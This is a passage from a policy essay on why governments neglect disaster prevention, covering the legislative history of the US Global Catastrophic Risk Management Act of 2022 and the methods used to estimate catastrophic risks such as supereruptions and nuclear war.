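| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

The amounts are in 2008 dollars and exclude grants to fire departments, most of which were related to terrorism. Healy and Malhotra calculated that spending one more dollar per person on preparedness, about $291 million in total, would have produced a net gain of around $4 billion.

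The study described voters as myopic, but not because they forget. Relief in the final year before an election had about the same effect on votes as relief over three years. Voters gave no credit for the largest preparedness projects, or for those that began and ended within one presidential term, when it was clear who was responsible. The study did not measure news coverage, so it could not show whether voters knew about the projects.

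A president's party may not lose much by failing to prevent a disaster either. Heersink, Jenkins and colleagues (2020) found that in presidential elections from 1972 to 2004, the party did worse in disaster-hit counties only where the other party was already safely ahead. Legislators can even lose votes by acting on a disaster's lessons. According to Climate Advocacy Lab's *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, members of Congress tend to support more environmental regulation after a hurricane hits their district, and then do worse at later elections. Most of the members who change their votes hold safe seats.

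Politicians can neglect prevention even when voters are fully rational. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which politicians know their own motives and voters do not. A voter who sees an expensive levee can't tell whether the official wanted to protect the town or reward a contractor. In the model, voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but still re-elect them at very high rates.

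### What voters say they want

The main challenge to Healy and Malhotra comes from Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They argue that election returns can't show what voters want, because people who support prevention may never hear that it has happened. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. After reading definitions of prevention and relief, 69 percent said the government should prioritize prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Strong majorities preferred prevention even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government.

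Gilens and colleagues also asked respondents to judge an imaginary governor running for re-election. Some versions of the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had refused to. The political benefit of spending more was 3.3 times larger for prevention than for relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

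They repeated part of the survey with 2,104 people in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent. Support for more spending fell by 6.6 points for prevention and 3 points for relief, but respondents still clearly preferred prevention when they had to choose. To check whether people act on these opinions, the team looked for state ballot measures on disaster prevention between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of the 11 (82 percent) that legislatures put on general-election ballots, compared with about 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. That difference amounts to less than one measure, and some of the votes followed a disaster.

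Other surveys find less enthusiasm for preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median respondent gave preparedness 48 percent. That is still a much larger share than it received from the federal government, which spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010.

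Legislators seem to underestimate how much voters care about disaster preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found that the public is as interested in preparedness as in relief. Legislators typically think voters care more about relief, according to *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief on the same research. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that officials are wrong to expect voters to punish spending on preparedness, provided that it isn't wasteful, has bipartisan support and is clearly explained. Those conditions are hard to meet in Congress.

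The two sets of findings are compatible if voters want prevention but rarely notice it. Every respondent saw the imaginary governor's record, whereas in a real campaign the news doesn't report that a levee held. The obvious remedy is publicity, and Healy and Malhotra describe one attempt. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic share of the presidential vote was 1.9 percent more favorable to the Democrats in the participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration canceled the program in 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck the Seattle area. The program was later credited with limiting the damage there.

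In a poll described in Change Research's *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community*, 34 percent of voters had confidence in the federal government's disaster preparedness and 64 percent had none. The split was mostly partisan, with 63 percent of Republicans confident and 11 percent of Democrats. Low confidence could lead people to demand better preparation, or to doubt that Washington would spend money on it well.

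All these surveys concern familiar disasters, and Gilens and colleagues limited theirs to weather and disease. Someone who wants stronger levees may have no opinion about nuclear winter or engineered pathogens, so the results are only indirect evidence of support for a body that deals with global catastrophes.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

In the familiar tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource because each of them bears only part of the cost. They usually get some warning. Fishers who are emptying a lake see their catches shrink and prices rise, and can agree on limits while there are still fish left. The law professor Jonathan Wiener contrasts this with risks so rare that no such signals arrive. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, identifies three main reasons why people neglect them:

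- **Unavailability.** People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of an example. No one can remember a nuclear winter.
- **Mass numbing.** Concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and may even shrink when the number is very large.
- **Underdeterrence.** The threat of lawsuits or punishment makes people careful, but it works badly when the harm would far exceed what the person responsible could pay, or would destroy the courts as well.

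The public usually worries more than experts do about vivid risks such as plane crashes, but Wiener argues that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. Wiener also thinks the best argument for precaution is the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty. Regulators who are uncertain about a new food additive can still correct a mistake after the first illnesses, but nobody could correct one after human extinction.

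The evidence that memory drives support for preparation is weaker than this account suggests. If memory had this effect, people who had lived through a disaster should want more preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino found no such pattern among their 2,618 respondents, whether they measured exposure by people's own accounts or by county records of damage and injuries. More patient respondents favored preparedness more. Respondents who read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion also moved a little over $5 million of their $100 million budget from relief to preparedness.

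In a 2005 review, Wiener acknowledges research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others showing that people sometimes exaggerate rare, dreaded risks and neglect routine ones. A vivid film or a recent near miss may make a danger easy to imagine. The uncommons argument therefore fits an obscure hazard such as a supereruption better than it fits nuclear war.

Posner hoped cost-benefit analysis would cut through the "psychological and political fogs" around these dangers. Bechtel and Mannino's experiment somewhat supports this, though it used a well-known disaster and found a modest effect. A risk body that regularly published estimates could at least remind legislators of a hazard when nothing had happened recently.

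### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described lawmaking as three mostly independent streams: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists have ready, and the political mood. A new law becomes likely when advocates can bring all three together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. Most windows close quickly. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examined the focusing events that open many of these windows. Focusing events are sudden, rare and harmful, and officials and the public learn about them at the same time.

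California's levees are a clear example. In January 2005, experts were calling the flood danger in the Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but their warnings had little effect. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The next year, according to Healy and Malhotra, 64 percent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. In Los Angeles County, 67 percent voted in favor, even though the county would gain little directly.

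After Hurricane Katrina, concern about flooding faded quickly even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there ranked hurricane protection first. The questions weren't identical, but the drop is too large for the wording to explain. The federal government had begun improving the city's levees after Hurricane Betsy in 1965 and planned to finish in 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was incomplete when Katrina arrived.

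A law written soon after a disaster tends to fit that disaster. Investigators report on what went wrong, victims ask for what they lacked, and legislators have little time to consider other dangers. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that the agency's growing emphasis on relief came partly from criticism of failures to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992. The attacks of September 11, 2001 shifted money toward terrorism. Preparedness spending rose if fire department grants are included, but spending on natural hazards fell to 53 cents per person in the years just before Katrina.

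Global catastrophes present a further difficulty because the focusing event has to be a smaller disaster of a similar kind. COVID-19 helped create the political opportunity for the 2022 Act, but an engineered pathogen could spread faster and kill a far larger share of the people it infects. The largest catastrophes might leave no functioning legislature to learn from them.

Advocates can prepare for a policy window by having a bill ready. Birkland found that earthquakes led Congress to discuss prevention more than hurricanes did, partly because engineers and earth scientists had already organized around the subject. A permanent office for catastrophic risk could play the same role for hazards without such a community, and an all-hazards law would be less tied to the most recent disaster.

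### Committees and budget rules

A bill covering every kind of catastrophe falls under several congressional committees. Each can delay it or remove the parts that affect its own programmes, and none gets full credit if it passes. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees with some authority over the Department of Homeland Security and urged each chamber to concentrate oversight in one committee. Congress left most of that arrangement in place. Overlap also lets a member whose proposal fails in one committee try another, but that works better for a narrow measure than for a broad one.

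Congress could create a select or joint committee on catastrophic risk, which could hold hearings across the whole subject. But Congress often gives such committees no power to send bills to the floor, and the existing committees would resist giving up that power.

Budget rules put prevention at a further disadvantage. The Congressional Budget Office's estimates for a bill usually cover ten years or less. A $2 billion flood barrier that lowered expected federal disaster spending by $100 million a year for 50 years would save $5 billion, without discounting. Only $1 billion of that would fall within the first ten years, so the barrier would look like a net loss. In practice the estimate would be even less favorable, because estimators normally give a bill no credit for disaster relief that future Congresses might not have to approve.

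Disaster relief is easier to fund than preparedness. Congress usually labels relief after a large disaster as emergency spending, which doesn't count against the limits on annual appropriations. Preparedness has to compete with everything else under those limits. A government can therefore refuse millions for a flood barrier and soon afterward spend billions on flood relief.

One remedy is to make funding for prevention grow with the cost of relief. Congress tried this in 2018 by allowing FEMA to set aside 6 percent of its estimated disaster grants for preparedness projects. But FEMA announced in April 2025 that it was ending the programme, and a group of states sued to keep it.

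Officials can do some things without changing budget rules or the electoral calendar. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge blames short-run political incentives for much of the neglect, but it also blames bureaucracies that lack technical expertise, manage risk badly and fail to imagine new dangers. According to the announcement *Governments need to take urgent action against global catastrophic risks* (2019), CSER made 59 proposals, which focus on helping governments understand the risks. In it, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, said that political systems might need fundamental reform but that there was no time to wait for it.

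### Early action and weak evidence

Legislatures do sometimes act early. In 1991, as the Soviet Union collapsed, Congress authorized $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons, without waiting for a warhead to be stolen. It has also directed NASA to search for dangerous asteroids, although no asteroid has ever destroyed a city. In both cases members could point to a specific danger, a known remedy and a modest price, and specialists had worked out the details beforehand. Legislatures can also overreact. Healy and Malhotra doubt that the government underinvests in every kind of preparedness, and mention airline security after 2001 as a possible case of overinvestment. These examples suggest that the obstacles make early action harder, particularly for hazards without an obvious remedy, but do not rule it out.

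Giving these threats low priority may also be sensible when the evidence is weak. As governments consider less probable disasters, the number to consider grows, and Wiener's 2005 review notes that this makes setting priorities nearly impossible. Legislators hear many warnings they can't check. Some turn out to be wrong, and each false alarm makes the public less attentive to the next warning. The biologist Jared Diamond, whose book *Collapse* Wiener reviewed alongside Posner's, rightly replies that a warning system with no false alarms would also miss real dangers, but this doesn't settle how many false alarms legislators should accept.

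This defense is strongest for expensive programmes against speculative hazards. The value of such a programme can depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody knows, so a legislator can reasonably vote against it. The defense is much weaker for pandemics, whose frequency analysts can at least estimate. It is also a poor reason to refuse an assessment, which costs far less than a programme and might improve the evidence. There is also little sign that Congress considered these risks and decided to set them aside, since it had no comprehensive assessment of them before the 2022 Act.

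## The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022

Congress ordered a comprehensive assessment of global catastrophic risks exactly six months after Senators Portman and Peters proposed one, which is quick for a subject with no organized constituency. The senators had also proposed a standing committee under the president, but it was cut from their text between August and October 2022. Several smaller provisions were cut between October and December. The resulting law gives DHS and FEMA a list of duties, with no dedicated funding and hardly any new powers.

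### From a stand-alone bill to the defense law

Peters and Portman introduced S. 4488 on June 23, 2022. Peters chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and Portman was its senior Republican, so they largely controlled the bill's first stage. In a committee press statement, *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, Peters argued that the threats were unlikely but hard to foresee, and that the country had to be able to function through them.

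As introduced, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* would have given the president 90 days to set up an interagency committee, co-chaired by a senior representative of the president and FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience. With the committee's support, the president would have assessed global catastrophic and existential risk, then reviewed the government's plans for keeping its essential functions running. The president would also have written a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after infrastructure failed.

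Twelve days after the Senate bill appeared, Representative Mark Green, a Tennessee Republican, filed nearly the same text as a proposed amendment to the House version of the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54* (2022) included the interagency committee and both of its co-chairs. Filing such an amendment is only a request for the House Rules Committee to allow a vote on it.

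Representative McCaul introduced the stand-alone House companion, H.R. 8574, on July 28. The House sent it to the Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure and the Committee on Foreign Affairs. On July 29 it went to a subcommittee on emergency management. The House history of the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* lists no later action.

The Senate bill did better. On August 3, with ten of its fourteen members present, the homeland security committee approved the bill by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. It first adopted a substitute that replaced the bill's full text, offered by Portman and Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat. According to the committee's report on the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, the substitute incorporated technical drafting help from federal agencies and added members to the interagency committee.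 Senators John Cornyn and Maggie Hassan signed on as cosponsors three days later, giving the bill two Republican and two Democratic sponsors.

On October 11, Peters and Portman offered a different version, without an interagency committee, as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill. It appears in the Congressional Record (2022) as the first item in a long package of homeland security and government management measures. The Senate never passed its own defense bill that year, so senior members of the two chambers negotiated a joint text. The House passed it on December 8, the Senate passed it a week later, and President Biden signed it on December 23.

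The homeland security committee filed its written report on S. 4488 on December 13, five days after the House passed the text without an interagency committee. The report still describes the August version, including the interagency committee and a continuity review that the law doesn't contain. Lawyers often use committee reports to work out what Congress meant by a law, but these differences make this one a poor guide.

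### How the text changed

| Provision | Introduced, June | Senate committee version, August | Sponsors' amendment, October | Enacted, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The president, with an interagency committee | The president, with an interagency committee | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Homeland Security and FEMA administrator |
| Entries on the list of officials | 16 | 18 | 18 | 16 |
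| Assessment | Once | Within a year, then every ten years | Within a year, then every ten years | Within a year, then every ten years |
| Forecast of changes in risk | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | 10 years |
| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Continuity-of-government report | Yes | Yes, with more topics | No | No |
| Plan for basic needs | Strategy within a year, then an implementation plan | Annex to existing plans, no deadline | Annex to existing plans, no deadline | Annex to existing plans, no deadline |
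| Duty to publish | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on authority | None stated | Leaves FEMA's emergency powers intact | Leaves FEMA's emergency powers intact | Same, and gives the Secretary almost no new authority |

Some of the changes strengthened the bill. The June bill called for a single assessment, and the August substitute added a repeat every ten years. The enacted text also gives FEMA's administrator a share in leading the assessment, whereas the October amendment had only required the Secretary to consult FEMA.

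The largest loss apart from the committee was the report on continuity of government. Due within 180 days of the assessment, it would have judged whether existing plans could keep essential functions going after a global catastrophe, hazard by hazard if necessary. It would also have proposed a budget and advised on whether to revise the two presidential orders that govern the subject. The version of the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* that the Senate committee approved added a study of gaps in technology and a plan to involve senior leaders more in exercises. The October amendment omits all of this. Continuity planning is a presidential responsibility and partly secret, so it may have made little sense to ask for such a review once the duties belonged to a cabinet secretary. This is an inference, but it is consistent with the committee and the report being dropped at the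 same time.

The October amendment dropped the Director of National Intelligence and the National Intelligence Council from the list of officials, but kept a review of how well intelligence collection and early warning systems could detect particular threats. The enacted law dropped the review too. This is odd, because the Senate committee's report had cited the Council's *Global Trends* forecast as a reason for the bill. DHS can still invite the intelligence agencies under a clause that covers other stakeholders, but it doesn't have to, and the law doesn't require anyone to tell Congress whether the country could detect an engineered pandemic in advance.

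The law also omits the Federal Reserve, which was on every list through October, but keeps the Treasury. The earlier texts included the financial sector among the systems that planners may assume have failed, but the law does not. The August substitute added the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and the October amendment added the Secretary of Transportation. All three are in the law, although the State Department took over what remained of USAID's work in July 2025.

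The shorter forecast period creates a small technical problem. Under the U.S. Code, experts must still estimate the total risk over the next 30 years, but they need to forecast how the risk will change over only the next ten. A 30-year estimate depends on what the expert assumes about years 11 to 30, and the law no longer requires an account of that assumption. For example, if a hazard has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring each year, the chance that it occurs at least once in 30 years is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 percent. If the annual chance doubles after the tenth year, the 30-year chance is 1 − (0.999¹⁰ × 0.998²⁰), or about 4.9 percent. The ten-year period may have been chosen to match the interval between assessments.

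Congress also changed which experts DHS must consult. Earlier versions of the bill specified experts on global catastrophic and existential risk, including people from universities, companies and other private institutions. The law instead refers to experts on each listed hazard, such as asteroids or nuclear war, and doesn't mention outside institutions. DHS could meet that requirement by talking to government volcanologists and epidemiologists who have never compared one catastrophe with another, but it hired RAND, which compared the hazards.

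The definition of a "catastrophic incident", the kind of event the annex has to address, became broader in August. In the June bill it meant the failure of critical infrastructure on a scale that threatened the welfare of the US population. It now covers any disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area", close to the wording Congress had used in FEMA's 2006 reform law. Hurricane Katrina would qualify, so planners can more easily reuse existing plans, but the annex could also more easily become another hurricane plan. The planning assumptions in the U.S. Code make that less likely, because they include state governments that can barely operate and a military too busy to help much.

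The changes to the secrecy rules drew less attention. The June and August texts required an unclassified assessment and a public strategy, each with an optional classified annex. The enacted law contains neither requirement. DHS published the assessment anyway, but the Act doesn't require it to publish the plan for basic needs or to send the plan itself to Congress.

### Why the committee disappeared

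There appears to be no published reason for dropping the committee. The Congressional Record prints the October amendment without comment, and the Senate report is still written as if the committee exists.

Peters and Portman removed the committee from their own text in October, so the defense bill's negotiators could not have cut it in December. The two senators may have been responding to a private objection from someone in the armed services committees or the White House, but none is on record. The agencies that gave technical help with drafting before the August vote left the committee in place, though that doesn't mean they approved of it.

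A general dislike of new bodies doesn't explain it well either, because the October package would have created another one, a DHS Economic Security Council. The council would have met at least every three months and briefed Congress every 180 days for four years. The Federation of American Scientists had expected some people to dismiss an interagency group as "unnecessary bureaucracy". But the council's members would all have come from one department, making it much less of an imposition than a committee drawn from the White House and more than a dozen agencies.

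Jurisdiction seems the most likely explanation. The sponsors' committee oversees DHS, so a duty for DHS was easy to include in a package of that committee's bills. A presidential committee that included the intelligence agencies and the Federal Reserve gave several other congressional committees a reason to object, and presidents tend to resist when Congress tells them how to organize their advisers. The later removal of the Federal Reserve and the financial sector is consistent with this explanation, since other committees oversee banking. But the same changes could have occurred because the agencies asked to be left out.

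No version of the bill gave the committee staff, a budget, a meeting schedule or power over any agency, which limits how much was lost without it. It could have met once, approved a report and never met again. But it would have had a co-chair who spoke for the president, whom other departments would have found harder to ignore than the Secretary of Homeland Security, who is only their own secretary's equal. A standing committee would also have given officials somewhere to bring new concerns during the long gap between assessments, which the Act does not provide.

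### What the Act requires, and by when

| Duty | Who carries it out | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment | Secretary of Homeland Security, with FEMA | December 23, 2023 |
| Annex on basic needs, added to each federal interagency operational plan | Secretary, with FEMA and the listed officials | None |
| Exercise to test the annex | FEMA administrator | One year after the annex is in place |
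| Report to Congress on the annex and the exercise | Secretary, with FEMA | One year after the exercise |
| Recommendations to Congress on readiness and extra powers | Secretary, with FEMA and the listed officials | None |
| Next assessment | Secretary, with FEMA | December 23, 2033 |

Only the assessments have calendar dates. The deadline for the exercise depends on when DHS adds the annex, and the deadline for the final report depends on when the exercise happens, so a delay to the annex delays everything after it without breaking a deadline. The June bill was stricter. Had it become law on the same day, the strategy would have been due in December 2023, the implementation plan by March 2024, the exercise by March 2025 and the report on the exercise by March 2026. The August substitute removed these dates when it replaced the strategy and the implementation plan with an annex. It also no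 longer required state, local and tribal governments and the owners of critical infrastructure to take part in the exercise.

The Code prints the provisions on the exercise, the recommendations and the final report in a note beneath the section on the annex, but they are as binding as the numbered sections.

*Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), an article dated November 13, reported that DHS had published the first assessment two weeks earlier, about ten months after the deadline. DHS may have sent it to Congress sooner, since the Act requires submission but not publication. The Act sets no penalty for missing a deadline. The four congressional committees that receive the assessment can hold a hearing or write a critical letter, and their interest probably matters more than the deadline.

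The next assessment should still be due by December 2033, even though the first was late. The law requires a report within a year of December 23, 2022, "and every 10 years thereafter", which most naturally means every ten years from the deadline. That interval is reasonable for supereruptions, whose probability hardly changes in a lifetime, but far too long for engineered pathogens or AI, where an assessment can be out of date within a year or two. DHS can update its work sooner, and the Act requires each assessment to propose ways of assessing the risks on an ongoing basis, but no one has to act on those proposals.

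### No new powers and no new money

The Act gives the Secretary of Homeland Security no new authority "except to coordinate and facilitate the development of the assessments and reports", under a clause in the U.S. Code that none of the earlier texts contains. The Secretary therefore can't use the Act to make the health department stockpile a drug or to stop a laboratory experiment. The Act also doesn't clearly entitle the Secretary to another department's data, because it requires DHS and FEMA to coordinate with senior designees of the listed officials but doesn't explicitly require those officials to cooperate.

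The clause fits awkwardly with the annex, which is neither an assessment nor a report. The Secretary must add the annex to the federal plans using only powers that DHS already had. Those powers are probably enough to write a plan, since DHS already coordinates national preparedness, but they are less likely to be enough if the plan depends on another department buying supplies or changing its priorities. The recommendations to Congress are supposed to deal with this, because they must cover any additional authorities that agencies need. In effect, DHS must write the plan before it asks for more powers, and Congress set no deadline for that request.

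A separate clause preserves FEMA's authority over civilian emergency management under the Stafford Act and the 2006 reform law. The clause was also in the August text, and mainly reassured FEMA that a new presidential committee wouldn't take over disaster response.

The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of November 9, 2022 gives little indication of what the Act would cost to carry out. The office expected no change in direct spending, which is spending that doesn't depend on annual appropriations, and a change in revenue of less than $500,000 over ten years. It found no mandates on states or companies. But it did not estimate the cost of officials' time, outside research and a national exercise, which all come out of annual budgets. The estimate was also based on the August version of the bill, which included the presidential committee.

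The Act doesn't authorize funding for the work either. The October package authorized appropriations for a neighbouring measure, on preparing communities for technological hazards, but not for the catastrophic risk work. DHS and FEMA had to fund that work from their existing budgets, where it competed with duties backed by lobbies.

### How supporters and critics read the law

The senators' description of the bill differed somewhat from its text. Their statement after the August vote, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, lists "AI systems gone awry", biotechnology accidents and solar flares among the dangers. No version of the bill names AI or solar flares, which leaves DHS to decide whether to cover them. The statement also calls the bill the Global Catastrophic Risk *Mitigation* Act,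 which suggests more effort to reduce the risks than the text required.

Carson and Rogers based their case on the assessment and the continuity review. They described continuity plans as the country's "last line of defense" and argued that officials couldn't protect the government against threats they didn't understand. Congress enacted the assessment but left out the review, so about half of their argument no longer applies to the law. The Federation of American Scientists wanted the government to update and test its plans regularly, but the Act requires only one exercise and doesn't require a schedule of updates.

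Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a research and advocacy group for Spanish-speaking countries, was more enthusiastic after enactment, calling the law a "significant step forward" and recommending similar laws elsewhere. Its summary claimed that no nation had previously analyzed global catastrophic risks in detail. This is plausible for all the risks taken together, although other governments had long assessed some of the same hazards. The group overstated the law's requirements when it wrote that sixteen agencies had to produce a comprehensive mitigation plan, along with measures for prevention. The Act lists sixteen officials with whom DHS must coordinate, and its only plan is for relief after a disaster.

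Open opposition to the bill is hard to find, perhaps because it threatened no one's budget. The more serious criticism is that nothing in the Act's text requires any agency to make a catastrophe less likely. The legislative recommendations in the assessment are limited to better ways of assessing risk, and the separate recommendations concern readiness and response, though DHS may add other matters. The June bill had the same limit, so the later cuts didn't cause it.

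Defenders of the Act can fairly argue that a government should know which risks are largest before it spends money on prevention, and that only a modest law was likely to pass in six months. Their case would be stronger if the Act required a next step, such as having the White House budget office respond to the assessment or having agencies say what they would do about it. The assessment currently goes to four congressional committees, and the legal process then stops until 2033.

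The Act has at least given people outside government something specific to ask about. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, helped launch Global Shield, an advocacy organization, with a $550,000 grant. In September 2024, nine months after the assessment was due and a month before it was published, Global Shield brought together members of Congress, FEMA and RAND to discuss how the law was being carried out. The interagency committee might have done some of this convening itself.

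### Attempts to change the Act since 2022

No member of the 118th Congress, which ended in January 2025, or of the 119th seems to have introduced a bill to amend the Act, fund it or revive the committee. In May 2026, the U.S. Code section *Assessment of global catastrophic risk* still began with the same requirement to coordinate with senior designees. Funding is harder to trace than amendments because Congress could support the work through DHS's general appropriations without naming the Act.

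The Congressional Record's *Disasters* index for 2026 lists two April bills with similar titles, which propose a Commission on Hazard Risk Assessment Tools (H.R. 8407) and a Commission on Natural Disaster Risk Management and Insurance (H.R. 8439). Judging by their names, they deal with measuring and insuring against familiar disasters, and neither would restore a committee on global catastrophic risk.

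H.R. 4669, which would take FEMA out of DHS according to EESI, an environmental policy institute, could affect the Act more. The Act assigns its main duties jointly to the Secretary and the FEMA administrator, which works most easily while the administrator reports to the Secretary. If FEMA became independent and Congress did not amend the Act, the Secretary would still have to give Congress an assessment and an annex, but the administrator, who has most of the planning staff, would work for a different agency.

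From January 2027, Dina Titus will be the only one of the Act's four original Senate and House sponsors who could still be in Congress to follow up on the annex. Portman retired from the Senate in January 2023, and neither Peters nor McCaul ran for re-election in 2026.

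## How governments assess catastrophic risk, and what the first US assessment found

The 2022 Act required DHS and FEMA to assess global catastrophic risks but left the method to them. Most of these events have never happened, so analysts can't look up how often they occur. They can instead count similar events in the distant past, trace the steps that lead to a disaster, ask experts, or plot risks on a chart of likelihood and impact. The RAND team that DHS hired drew on published studies that used all these methods, but chose not to make probabilities its main result, although the law called for them.

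### Counting past events

If an event has happened once every 15,000 years on average, its chance in any one year is about 1 in 15,000, or 6.7 in 100,000. Willis and colleagues at RAND give this figure for a supereruption. The chance of at least one supereruption over 30 years is 1 − (1 − 0.000067)³⁰, or about 0.2 percent.

Geologists have revised that interval a great deal. Published estimates range from 714,000 years down to 14,300, and the newest are the shortest. Eruption deposits erode or get buried, and later models do more to correct for the missing ones. The 14,300-year estimate comes from ice cores. A large enough eruption leaves sulfur in both Greenland and Antarctica, and researchers found three layers from supereruptions that occurred between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago. Geologists have found rock deposits from only one of the three. Three eruptions are a small sample, statistically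 compatible with an average interval anywhere from about 6,000 to 80,000 years. Across that range, the chance of a supereruption in 30 years stays below 1 percent, which is precise enough for most planning.

Asteroid risk is even easier to assess, because astronomers can track individual objects as well as count craters. According to Willis and colleagues, an object about 30 metres across, which could destroy a city, reaches Earth roughly once a century. One about 3 kilometres across, which could cause devastation worldwide, reaches Earth about once in 10 million years.

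The method is of little use for events that have no precedent. Two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and no nuclear war has broken out in the 77 years since. But if the chance of war had been 3.8 percent every year, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of no war in that period. The record therefore can't rule out a 3.8 percent annual chance at the usual level of confidence, and over 30 years that would add up to 69 percent. The record also doesn't show whether the chance is changing. It is even less useful for estimating the risk of human extinction, because anyone able to consult it would find that humans had survived so far, however high the risk had been.

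### Tracing causes and effects

Researchers can also break a catastrophe into steps and study each one separately. A nuclear war could cause a famine if cities burn, the fires produce soot, the soot rises into the stratosphere and blocks sunlight, and crops fail in the cold. Researchers can study fires, soot and crops without observing a nuclear war.

Willis and colleagues used a chain like this to ask whether nuclear winter could cause human extinction. They imagined 50 weapons of 15 kilotons each, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, striking every city with at least 10 million people. In the worst case, the fires would put just under 165 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, compared with between 750 million and 2.5 billion tonnes from the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The researchers concluded that nuclear winter was unlikely to kill everyone, although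 it could still cause famine over large areas.

The worst case in the same calculation assumes that at least 80 percent of the soot reaches the stratosphere. Another study put the share at 6 percent, which would cut the total to less than 10 million tonnes. Whether a war of this kind would starve billions of people or far fewer may depend largely on that share, so it is an obvious subject for research funding.

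Causal models can also correct the error of counting large eruptions and assuming they all affect the climate equally. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about 0.5°C for a year. The 2022 eruption of Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha‘apai was not much smaller on the scale volcanologists use, but it released only about 2 percent as much sulfur and may have cooled the Earth by just 0.004°C.

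Analysts can put probabilities on the steps leading to a disaster and multiply them. If a serious crisis between nuclear powers occurred once every 20 years, and one in five such crises led to war, the annual chance of war would be 1 percent. Those figures are invented, but the mathematician Martin Hellman used similar techniques to estimate the risk at about 1 percent a year, with a range from 0.3 to 3 percent. Writing out the steps makes it easier to see where people disagree, but analysts still have to estimate each probability, and if they overlook a route to disaster, their answer will be too low.

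### Expert judgment and forecasting tournaments

When neither the historical record nor a model gives a probability, experts have to estimate it. In a structured elicitation, analysts define the event carefully so that every expert answers the same question, and they collect each estimate in private. The experts then see one another's reasons and may revise their estimates before the analysts combine them. Some analysts also test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to the estimates of those who do well.

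Forecasting tournaments go further by scoring people's forecasts against what happens. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave 90 percent to an event that happened would score 0.01, which is better than the 0.25 scored by one who gave it 50 percent. People who are consistently more accurate than others over hundreds of questions are called "superforecasters".

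Scoring forecasts barely works for catastrophes. If one person puts the chance of a disaster at 1 percent, another puts it at 8 percent, and nothing happens, they score 0.0001 and 0.0064, where lower is better. The first person does slightly better even if the true chance was 8 percent. Organizers therefore have to assume that people who are good at predicting next year's elections are also good at predicting the end of civilization, which nobody has shown.

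In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament that asked superforecasters and specialists about catastrophic risks. Willis and colleagues include its results for nuclear war.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2030 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.83% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | 4% |
| Human extinction from nuclear war by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% |

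The specialists gave higher estimates throughout, and more than seven times as high for extinction. Months of discussion did little to bring the groups' estimates closer. The specialists' estimates may be higher because they know more, or because people who fear a hazard are more likely to make a career of studying it. The results can't distinguish between these explanations.

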